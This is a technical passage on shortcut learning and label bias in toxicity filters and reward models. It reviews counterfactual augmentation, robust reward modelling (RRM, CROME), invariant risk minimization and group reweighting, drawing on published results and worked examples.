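Preference data contain little AAE. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public training data of 13 of the models. The classifier gave an average probability of AAE between 5% and 8%, compared with 39% for the human-written AAE texts. Yang's results suggest that pretraining doesn't make up for this shortage. In nine pretrained language models, translating a text into AAE changed the training update about as much as deleting 15% of its characters.

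A lack of African American English (AAE) in the training data could also make reward models consistently favour mainstream English. Annotators have good reason to prefer responses without spelling mistakes, and a reward model trained on little AAE may penalise its grammar and spelling as errors. The preference could also come from pretraining. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six language models it tested assigned higher probability to mainstream continuations than to AAE ones, even after a passage in AAE. The consistent results on translated pairs are therefore weak evidence of label bias.

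Annotators can only mark AAE responses down if they see some, so the lack of data more likely explains the fall in accuracy. Label bias could matter more if developers add AAE responses and ask language models to choose between them and mainstream ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* found that some dialect gaps in models' ratings grew when the models saw both versions together, as they would when labelling preferences.

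The repairs also differ. Relabelling existing pairs would correct biased choices but add no AAE. New pairs would add the missing AAE, but fluent speakers should label them, as with posts for a safety filter. Some pairs should contain a better response in AAE and a worse one in mainstream English, because these pairs separate dialect from quality.

Fluent AAE speakers might still choose mainstream responses. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A preference for mainstream responses may therefore reflect what some users want, unlike choosing "1234" over a refusal, which is a mistake regardless of dialect.

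Developers could ask annotators separately which response has the better content and which dialect they want the chatbot to use. Their answers would be a simple version of the reasons that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want annotators to give. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that such reasons helped reward models rely on the right features, though it studied preferences between sequences of actions rather than between chatbot responses.

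## How much does training on counterfactual examples help?

Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training examples, each edited to change one attribute. The label either changes to fit the edit or stays the same. Xue and colleagues made edits of this kind when they turned harmful queries into harmless ones. A developer who has found a likely shortcut with a causal graph can use such edits to try to remove it before training.

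### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

A label-changing edit alters what makes a text harmful and keeps the rest. For example, an editor might turn an attack on a politician into polite criticism in the same dialect. In the moderation graph, this intervention deletes the arrow from topic to true harm in the copies. On the invented platform, 26% of AAE posts and 14% of other posts were attacks. If an editor adds a copy of every post with the harm reversed, attacks make up half of the posts in each dialect. That is far more than on the platform itself, so the developer has to adjust the filter's threshold.

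A label-keeping edit changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the dialect or an identity term, and copies the original label. If the edit changes the dialect, the causal graph for the copies has no arrow from topic to dialect. Annotators never see the copies, so the new dialect can't affect their labels, but each copy repeats any mistake they made in labeling the original.

Countering the refusal shortcut in guard models requires edits that leave the label unchanged. WildGuardMix has no refusals labelled harmful, but a developer could copy each harmful response to a harmful prompt, put a sentence of refusal in front of the copy, and keep the harmful label. The rule "refusals are harmless and everything else is harmful" would then agree with 64% of the labels on responses to harmful prompts, down from 89%. A guard would have to use the text after the refusal to classify the edited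 copies correctly.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They had people revise texts until a different label applied. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule for these revisions, which banned any edit that wasn't necessary to flip the label.

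Classifiers trained on only the original reviews or only the edited ones were sensitive to irrelevant features such as mentions of a film's genre. Classifiers trained on both were less sensitive, which would be expected because the edits reverse the verdict but keep the genre. If 70% of the original reviews of horror films are negative, 30% of the edited ones are, so the correlations between genre and verdict cancel out when the two sets are combined.

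The same project edited SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. Pairs are labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so a model that sees only the second sentence should do badly, but such a model reached 69% accuracy. Editors rewrote the first sentence of each pair in two ways, so that the same second sentence appeared with different labels. When Kaushik and colleagues retrained the model on the original and edited pairs together, its accuracy fell to 44%. This drop is a good result because it means the second sentence reveals less about the label.

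The table shows the accuracy of models that saw both sentences.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300, mostly edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With training sets of 8,300 pairs each, using mostly edited pairs raised accuracy by 20 points on pairs with an edited first sentence but lowered it by 4 points on original pairs. Much of that drop probably occurred because the edited set was less varied, having been built from only 1,670 original pairs. Training on half a million original pairs gave better results than training on the edited set in two of the three tests.

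Some of the 20-point gain may come from models learning how editors tend to rewrite sentences, since the same process produced the edited training and test pairs. A model trained only on pairs with an edited first sentence got 66.3% of such pairs right but only 50.6% of the original pairs. Pairs from a third source would better test whether a model has learned the intended rule.

Minimal edits also teach a model only about the features that editors change. The quickest way to make an attack harmless is often to delete the insult. A filter trained on many such pairs learns that insults matter but learns little about politely worded threats, and it may rely on insults even more than before. A developer could ask editors to make the same post harmless in several ways, for example by changing the target or adding context.

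Editing texts by hand is expensive, so *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) automates it. The program finds pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book", to identify words that seem to determine the label. It then replaces such words with antonyms and reverses the label. For example, the negative review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes the positive review "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me". The word "free", which is common in negative reviews, now appears in a positive one too.

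Adding reversed copies of reviews removes a shortcut only to the extent that the program finds something to edit. Suppose 100 reviews contain "free" and 80 of them are negative. If every review gets a copy with the opposite sentiment that still contains "free", the word appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews. If only half of the negative reviews and half of the positive ones get a copy, it appears in 90 negative and 60 positive reviews, so 60% of the reviews containing "free" are still negative.

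In the experiments, ordinary classifiers lost 10 to 37 points of accuracy on reviews that people had edited, and training on automatic edits improved accuracy on those reviews by 12 to 25 points. The method would be harder to use for harmful language, because few insults have antonyms and replacing a word seldom removes a threat.

### When the original label is wrong

Label-keeping edits can spread label bias instead of removing it. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, annotators wrongly flagged 20% of harmless posts in dialect A and 5% in dialect B. Suppose the developer translates every post into the other dialect and copies its label. A filter that learns the labels perfectly would then make these mistakes:

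| Training data | Harmless A posts flagged | Harmless B posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts and labels | 20% | 5% |
| Translated copies added, labels kept | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A posts relabelled after translation into B | 5% | 5% |

With the copies, the filter treats both dialects alike, so it would pass a test of counterfactual invariance. But it does so by flagging two and a half times as many harmless B posts as before. The last row assumes that annotators read the translations as accurately as other B posts. Their labels replace the old ones, which removes the extra mistakes.

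Zhou and colleagues used machine translation to relabel tweets in a collection of 86,000. They gave GPT-3 four sample translations and had it translate tweets in African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets this way, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

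They compared the result with methods that don't change the labels. One trains the classifier alongside a second model whose only input is the dialect, to reduce the classifier's reliance on dialect. Another keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to learn. The table also shows how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey.

| Method | False positive rate on AAE tweets | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
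|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling through translation | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate and the smallest gap between Black and white authors, at 3.7 points compared with 5.4 for ordinary training. Training on only the hardest third of the examples gave a false positive rate almost as low, but the gap was still 5.3 points. Label bias would explain the difference, because only relabelling corrects the toxic labels on friendly tweets in African American English.

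The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, since every label change was from toxic to harmless on an AAE tweet. Relabeling 954 randomly chosen AAE tweets from toxic to harmless might also have reduced flagging of AAE, so that comparison would show how much the translations contributed. The classifiers that judged the translations were also trained on the dataset's biased labels.

The test could also have underestimated the benefit. As in the study by Sap and colleagues, the false positive rate leaves out friendly tweets that annotators marked as toxic, so it doesn't improve when the relabelled classifier correctly lets them through. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test labels are biased, and they warn against using GPT-3 translations in real systems. They recommend translations written by people and labels from AAE speakers.

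### Swapping identity terms

Identity terms are easier to swap than dialects, because a program can replace "gay" with "straight" or "she" with "he". But giving the new text the original label assumes that the swap doesn't change whether the text is harmful. Zhou and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails, because replacing a minority group with a majority group can change what a sentence means. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old demand that women stay out of public life, while "Men belong in the kitchen" may be a joke about that demand.

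Swaps can also cause problems when they preserve the meaning. *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes directed comments, which target a person or group, from descriptive ones, which report facts. It gives "Seeking transgender rights is extreme" as a directed, toxic comment and "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists" as a descriptive, harmless one. Perspective classified both as toxic.

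If most directed comments in a dataset are about women and most descriptive ones are about men, gender and intent are correlated. Training a filter to ignore gender may then also make it less sensitive to intent, even though intent should affect the label.

To prevent this, Balashankar and colleagues generated 130,721 sentences from templates that let them vary identity and intent separately. They trained BERT to give similar scores when only the identity changed and different scores when changing the intent also changed the label. They also weighted some examples more heavily to break the link between identity and intent.

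This training improved the ranking of toxic above harmless comments by 0.5% overall, and by 7% for comments that mention Black people, compared with ordinary BERT. The resulting model did better than one trained only on identity swaps on descriptive comments about every group, but worse on directed comments about women, LGBT people and people with disabilities. This means a filter that learns to allow descriptive comments may also allow some attacks.

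Even successful swaps may leave visible differences between groups. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) trained BERT on comments about women or men, with and without gender-swapped copies. They measured how much swapping the gender in comments changed the share flagged as toxic, and how much that share differed between real comments about women and men.

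| | Effect of changing male terms to female | Women minus men, real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.89 points | −2.79 points |
| Gender-swapped copies added | +0.25 points | −3.02 points |

Training on gender-swapped comments removed most of the effect of gender terms but didn't reduce the gap in how often the filter flagged real comments about women and men. With ordinary training, the filter flagged comments about women less often, even though changing a comment's terms from male to female made a flag more likely.

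The remaining gap isn't necessarily an error, because annotators labelled different shares of the comments about women and men toxic. But it could also come from gendered cues that weren't on the list of swapped terms. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a simple word-based model to guess people's occupations from their biographies, then set its weights for a list of gender terms to zero. Swapping those terms could no longer affect its answers, yet its accuracy still differed between women and men in most occupations.

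### Setting an effect to its estimated size

Some cues should influence a classifier, but less than they do. "Kill" is some evidence of a threat, although it also appears in harmless comments. A score of "8/10" in a film review helps to classify its sentiment when the rest of the text is ambiguous. If a developer creates counterfactual examples by removing these cues and always keeping the label, the classifier learns to ignore them.

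Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, instead estimate each word's causal effect on the label and train the classifier to match it. They call the method Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG). In their causal graph, the writer's intent is a common cause of the word and the rest of the text:

```
intent → word         → label
intent → rest of text → label
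```

Angry writers are more likely to use "kill" and to write other hostile things. Simply comparing comments with and without "kill" therefore mixes the word's effect on the label with the effect of the hostility around it. Bansal and Sharma want to estimate the average change in the label when the word changes and the rest of the text stays the same.

They first train a model g to predict the label Y from the word T and the rest of the text X. They then compute

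effect = average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of [α(X, T) × (Y − g(X, T))].

The first part is the model's estimate, which may be wrong because the model can attribute the effect of the surrounding text to the word. The second part corrects this estimate using the model's errors, with more weight on texts where the word's presence or absence is unusual. In principle, if 80% of similar texts contain the word, a text that contains it gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. If only 5% do, the weight is 20. An otherwise peaceful comment containing "kill" therefore gets much more weight than one where "kill" appears among other violent words.

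This correction needs positivity. If a word never appears in peaceful comments, its separate effect can't be estimated from the data. If it rarely appears in them, the weights become huge and the estimate unstable. To reduce this problem, the researchers train a network to produce the weights directly instead of dividing by an estimated probability. In a test with artificial labels, a true effect of 50 points and little overlap, BERT's estimate with this method was off by 1.5 points on average. The uncorrected estimate was off by 17 points, and the estimate that divided by probabilities was off by 31.

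The method then adds copies of the training texts with the word inserted or removed. The larger the word's estimated effect, the more likely a copy is to get the opposite label. The table shows BERT's accuracy on toxic comments and film reviews. The researchers had adjusted the datasets so that one cue strongly predicted the label.

| Treatment of the cue | Comments, all | Comments, harmless with "kill" | Reviews, all | Reviews, negative with a high score |
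|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4% | 5.8% | 89.0% | 5.8% |
| Effect set to its estimate | 79.7% | 10.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |
| Effect set to zero | 78.9% | 11.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| Cue deleted from the text | 78.4% | 15.2% | 78.7% | 79.4% |

Setting the effect to its estimate gave the best overall accuracy on both datasets, but the gains were small. The classifier still wrongly flagged about 90% of harmless comments containing "kill". Deleting the word helped only a little more, so the classifier must also have reacted to other features of these comments. On film reviews, setting the effect to zero was almost as accurate overall as using the estimate, and more than twice as accurate on negative reviews with high scores.

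Label bias is a more basic problem, because FEAG estimates a cue's effect on the recorded label. If annotators misread AAE, dialect affects that label, so even a perfect estimate would include their mistake, and training with FEAG would pass it on to the classifier. FEAG lets developers set the effect to zero instead, but they have to decide from other knowledge that it should be zero.

Bansal and Sharma also use the estimates to look for annotators' biases. In a large set of comments, "guys" raised the probability of a toxic label by 0.1 points, "racist" by 15, "black" by 13 and "gay" by 22. They suggest that the figures for "black" and "gay" may show bias, since these words should have no effect on toxicity. That is plausible, but people also use "gay" as an insult, which does make a comment more harmful. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking annotators to label comments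 that use the word descriptively and the same comments without it.

### Swapping responses between prompts

Reward models have many possible shortcuts, including length, formatting and stock phrases, and nobody can list them all. Liu and colleagues therefore designed an augmentation for their robust reward model (RRM) that doesn't need a list. Their causal graph divides everything about two responses into contextual quality, which depends on the prompt, and artifacts, which don't:

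```
prompt    → contextual quality → preference
responses → contextual quality
responses → artifacts    - ? - → preference
```

Liu and colleagues prove that preference data can't always show whether the arrow from artifacts to preference exists. Suppose the preference depends on the score 3S, where S is the difference in contextual quality, and the difference in artifacts A is always exactly 2S. Then 3S = S + A, so a model that uses only quality and one that also rewards artifacts make identical predictions. This is an extreme case. If quality and artifacts sometimes favor different responses, enough data can separate their effects, as with truthfulness and instruction-following in the previous section.

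To create such cases, the researchers combine each prompt's own two responses with four responses to two other prompts, which makes 15 possible pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and that response is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither response belongs, and the pair is labeled a tie. A long, well-formatted response to a different prompt therefore loses to a short response that belongs to the prompt.

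Liu and colleagues' labelling rules imply something weaker than their claim that training on these pairs removes the arrow from artifacts to preference. A calculation with their own illustration shows this. Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of the original pairs.

| Pair | Number per prompt | Label | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses belong to the prompt | 1 | Original choice | 80% |
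| One response belongs | 8 | That response wins | 50% |
| Neither belongs | 6 | Tie | No winner |

In these eight pairs, the longer response wins 50% of the time on average because preferred and rejected responses appear equally often on each side, so their differences in length cancel out. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the longer response wins (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9 of the time, or about 53%, so length barely predicts the winner on average. In the original pair, however, the longer response still wins 80% of the time.

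A reward model could learn to pick the response that belongs to the prompt and, if both do, the longer one. This rule would agree with 98% of the labels on pairs with a winner and all of the labels on ties. In normal use, both responses almost always belong to the prompt, so this model would prefer longer answers. The proof does not account for this because it relies on independence in the added pairs and does not cover the original ones.

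The augmentation could still discourage the shortcut. A model that gives every long response a bonus gets the ties wrong, so it has to learn a more complicated rule that applies the bonus only to relevant responses. The researchers also took a random half of the added pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong or uncertain. This probably removed many pairs where length predicted the winner. In the final data, preferred responses were on average slightly shorter than rejected ones. The original length bias was also milder than in the illustration, with about 60% of preferred responses being longer, rather than 80%.

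The experiments suggest that the augmentation weakens shortcuts. Before training, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred responses. In the original pairs, the phrase never appeared in a rejected response, so it always marked the preferred one. When the reward models later chose the best of several responses, some with the phrase added at random, the RRM chose responses with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did.

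Adding counterfactual examples to the training data raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Reasoning accuracy may have fallen because the added pairs rank even a wrong solution to a mathematics problem above every answer to a different problem, which rewards relevance more than correctness.

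Liu and colleagues then used the reward models to choose training examples for a chatbot and compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval-2, a chat benchmark.

| Reward model | Win rate adjusted for length | Unadjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, which separates length from quality | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
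| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

The adjusted win rate rose by 19 points but the unadjusted one by only 2, so the main change was that the chatbot won about as often with answers 29% shorter. ODIN, which addresses only length, achieved more than three quarters of the adjusted gain. The ties made almost no difference. The benefit seems to have come mostly from relying less on length, and this benchmark offers little evidence about other artifacts.

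Other researchers have confirmed that the method helps. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) call it a strong baseline, although chatbot training stayed stable for longer with their own method. Their method trains a language model to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly, then adds these to the data as rejected responses. These examples target a particular model's weaknesses, which responses to random prompts expose only by chance.

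### Editing the quality of a response

A reward model needs training pairs of relevant responses that differ in quality and little else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called CROME to create such pairs. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites a response to make one quality better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model is trained to score the better version higher.

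These are label-changing edits, so the developer has to identify what makes an answer good but doesn't have to list the shortcuts. They also address the weakness in RRM's data, because both responses answer the question. But a rewrite can bring a shortcut with it, for example if a clearer answer is also longer. CROME therefore also shows pairs of responses with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a tie, the training penalty is

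−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. If clarity and length went together in the rewrite, neither should earn a higher score once the question is irrelevant. As in RRM, a model could satisfy the ties by rewarding length only in relevant answers.

The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of ordinary, RRM and CROME reward models trained on UltraFeedback. These versions were built on the language model Gemma-2-9B and compared two responses directly.

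| Method | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| CROME | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The comparison covered three language models and two kinds of reward model. RRM beat ordinary training on average in all six combinations, by 1 to 12 points, and CROME beat RRM by 1 to 6 points. CROME's advantage was most consistent on safety, where it led RRM by at least 6 points in every combination. On difficult chat questions, RRM beat CROME in three of the six.

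Some of CROME's advantage may come from Gemini's knowledge rather than from the design of the edits. Adding a factual error to an answer requires knowledge of the facts, and the reward model can learn those facts from the resulting pair. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, CROME's lead over RRM in the setting shown above shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. The method still works with a weaker editor, as they conclude, but using Gemini seems to account for about half of the original lead.

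The researchers also varied the ties. Models trained only on the quality edits did worse than models also trained on some kind of tie, so label-changing edits alone weren't enough to deal with the shortcuts. One alternative to using unrelated questions was to paraphrase a response and label the two versions a tie. Paraphrasing is the obvious label-keeping edit, but the researchers found that it can accidentally change the content, and that the resulting style differences don't resemble those found when a reward model is in use.

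Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on reWordBench, which changes RewardBench's texts in 23 ways that should preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. CROME was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23, but its accuracy was still about 20% lower than on the original texts. RRM's was about 22% lower.

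## How much do invariance and reweighting methods help?

A developer can also leave the training texts unchanged and adjust how the model learns from them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, the best-known way to do this without having to name the shortcut. IRM needs training data from several environments, which are settings that produced data under different conditions, such as two forums or two years.

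### Learning what stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green. The model had to separate low digits from high ones, but a random quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that classified every digit correctly would match only 75% of the labels. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

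Ordinary training gives colour more weight than the digit because colour predicts the training labels better. But the best weight for colour is log 4 (1.39) in one environment and log 9 (2.20) in the other, so no single weight suits both. The best weight for the digit is log 3 (1.10) in both. IRM is designed to learn a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

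Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because each candidate requires finding the best classifier for every environment. The practical version of IRM instead multiplies the model's score f by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

sum over environments e of [ Lₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Lₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ],

where Lₑ is the average loss in environment e. If making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there isn't zero and the model pays a penalty. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. On the coloured digits, an ordinary model got 17% of the test labels right and IRM got 66.9%.

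IRM doesn't require a causal graph, but it assumes that the label's expected value given its direct causes is the same in every environment. Everything else may differ. In a simple example from the same paper, X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. The variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both. Reweighting the environments wouldn't stop the predictor from using X₂, because the weight of X₂ would stay between 0.91 and 0.95 in any mixture of them.

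The environments also have to differ in how strongly shortcuts correlate with the label, so two random halves of a dataset won't work. But if real forums also differ in their share of attacks, IRM can discourage the model from using a good feature. Suppose an insult appears in 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless posts on both forums of the invented platform. Attacks make up 30% of posts in the politics forum and 10% in the recipe forum, so a post with the insult is an attack 87% of the time in the politics forum and 64% in the recipe forum. IRM would then discourage the model from relying on the insult, even though this gap comes only from the different shares of attacks. A developer could avoid this by first giving each environment the same share of attacks.

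### IRM on toxic comments

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) applied IRM to Civil Comments, the source of the comments in *WILDS*. In this dataset, about 28% of comments that mention Black people are toxic, compared with 11% overall. The researchers exaggerated such associations in two training environments, where mention of an identity matched the toxic label 80% and 90% of the time, and reversed them in the test environment, where it matched 10% of the time. Half of the comments in each environment were toxic.

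They trained simple classifiers on numerical representations of the comments from a pretrained language model. The table shows accuracy.

| Identity | Ordinary, similar data | IRM, similar data | Ordinary, reversed data | IRM, reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% |

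IRM helped for three of the four identities. For comments about Black people, the average gap in error rates between comments with and without the identity also fell, from 49.6 to 29.8 points. But Adragna and colleagues estimated that a classifier unaffected by the identity could reach 80% on the reversed data, so IRM achieved only about a third of the possible improvement there.

They then examined what IRM had learned. When they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which is usually larger for longer comments, IRM reached 62.3% on the reversed data. When they used the average of the vectors, which removes most information about length, it got 50% on both kinds of data. They concluded that IRM had probably learned to use comment length, which happened to predict toxicity about equally well in every environment. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, and the cue might fail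 on a site with a strict character limit.

The 50% result may exaggerate the role of length, because averaged word vectors still contain information about insults. A classifier that gives every comment the same score also gets 50%, and when half the comments in each environment are toxic, its IRM penalty is zero. Training may have collapsed to this solution.

The researchers also chose the training settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. They tried 50 random settings for each method and kept the one with the best combined accuracy on similar and reversed data. A developer who doesn't know how the next platform will differ can't choose settings this way, so the results in the table are probably better than that developer would get.

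### Objections to IRM

IRM can fail if there are too few environments. Suppose the training data comes from two forums, and each post has a numerical score for how strongly it mentions football and another for politics. In one forum, toxic posts average +2 for football and +1 for politics, and in the other they average +1 and +2. Harmless posts have the negatives of these averages, and the spread is the same everywhere. Each cue's usefulness varies between forums, but the sum of the two scores averages +3 in toxic posts and −3 in harmless ones in both. The sum would therefore satisfy IRM's invariance condition, and a model that used it would have a lower loss than one that relied only on harmful content.

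*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this result. With linear models and unlimited data, IRM reliably finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than unstable features. Text has thousands of possible cues, so few developers have enough data sources to meet this condition.

Their result for nonlinear models is worse. They construct a model that ignores the unstable features on almost all the training data but uses them on data that is sufficiently different. Its penalty is almost zero because the penalty depends only on the training data. If the correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. Training environments varied enough to rule out such a model would also be varied enough for ordinary training to work.

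Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem requires many environments, but two were often enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that bad solutions exist and can score well, but not that training always finds them. Later work tried to improve the method. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes a nonlinear version, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats training as a game between environments, with similar or better accuracy and much less variation. Both still need several informative environments.

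*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical penalty used in invariant risk minimization can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and that the resulting model can do worse than an ordinary one in new environments. The penalty tests only whether rescaling all the scores would help, so different mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a filter gives half of the posts in one environment a score of 2, which means an 88% chance of being toxic, and the other half a score of 1, which means 73%. If 83% of each half are toxic, the overestimate and the underestimate nearly cancel. The penalty is then almost zero, although a better classifier would give both halves the same score.

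In their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, compared methods for dealing with new environments on several image datasets. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any of them. One reply in IRM's defense is that few of those datasets had a strong shortcut that reversed in the test data, which is the case IRM was designed for.

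*Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, a 2024 paper by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, questions the goal of relying only on causal features. In 16 prediction tasks on topics such as health and employment, Nastl and Hardt compared models that used every available feature with models limited to likely causes of the outcome. The models with every feature were more accurate in new settings in all 16 tasks. However, the tasks used tables of data rather than text, and people had to judge which features were causes. IRM could still protect against the worst case, even if most non-causal features stay useful under ordinary changes between settings. But a developer would then need some reason to expect a reversal as extreme as the one in Adragna and colleagues' test.

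### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

A developer who already knows the cue can use it more directly. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 mention some identity. Among those, 300 are labelled toxic and 700 harmless. Among the rest, 800 are toxic and 8,200 harmless. Group reweighting gives each of these four groups the same total weight:

| | Labelled toxic | Labelled harmless |
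|---|---|---|
| Mentions the identity | 300 comments, weight 8.3 each | 700 comments, weight 3.6 each |
| Doesn't mention it | 800 comments, weight 3.1 each | 8,200 comments, weight 0.3 each |

Before reweighting, 30% of comments that mentioned the identity were toxic, compared with 9% of the others. After reweighting, both figures were 50%, so mentioning the identity no longer predicted the label. Sagawa and colleagues' method is similar but adjusts the weights during training, focusing on the group with the highest loss.

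A large network can get around the weights. It can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the few that contradict it, which leaves little pressure to learn anything better. Last-layer retraining, which Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed, tries to avoid this:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal representation into a prediction.
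3. Take a sample with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit a new last layer on that sample.

This can work if the network has learned to represent harm but gives too much weight to the identity. The new layer has few parameters, so it takes little compute to train and is less able to memorise examples.

The developer must know the cue to form the groups that both methods use. A developer who doesn't know it can instead balance the labels alone, or train a model once, find its mistakes and retrain with more weight on those examples. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tried both alternatives on CivilComments with models trained from scratch. Worst-group accuracy was 53.3% with ordinary training, 58.1% with balanced labels and 55.6% with reweighted mistakes.

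### Groups from automatically found cues

*UNMASK* groups training examples automatically by the cues it finds, since each cue is a line of code that can run on every example. For each cue, the procedure takes equal numbers of examples from every combination of cue and label, then pools the samples. On CivilComments, last-layer retraining on these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

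Earlier work reported 70.1% for last-layer retraining with hand-labelled groups. Ravuru and Srivastava quote that figure but didn't repeat the experiment, and their own result varied by about 2 points between runs. The results therefore suggest that automatic groups did about as well as hand-labelled ones on this dataset, but don't show that they did better.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with identity. The researchers also built groups from the ten words most strongly associated with the labels, all of which were insults. Retraining on those groups still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8% on average, though results varied widely between runs. Ordinary BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its main failure there was missing toxic comments, not flagging harmless ones. Balanced groups contain far more toxic comments than the original data, which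 makes a filter more likely to flag comments.

The same project tested product of experts, a method that first trains a small model on only the known cues. While the main model trains, the method combines the two models' predictions, so learning what the cues already explain does little to reduce the main model's training loss. The developer then discards the small model.

The choice of cues changed which comments this method got wrong. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding cues, *UNMASK*'s cues made BERT 0.1 to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, with the largest gains on comments mentioning Black and LGBTQ people. But they also made BERT 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. A filter that gives less weight to an identity term is less likely to flag both friendly comments containing the term and attacks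 on the people it refers to.

Average accuracy across the 16 groups barely changed. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with *UNMASK*'s cues and 69.3% with the ten insults, so a developer who looked only at that number would choose the insults. Someone mainly worried about silencing harmless comments might reasonably choose *UNMASK*'s cues.

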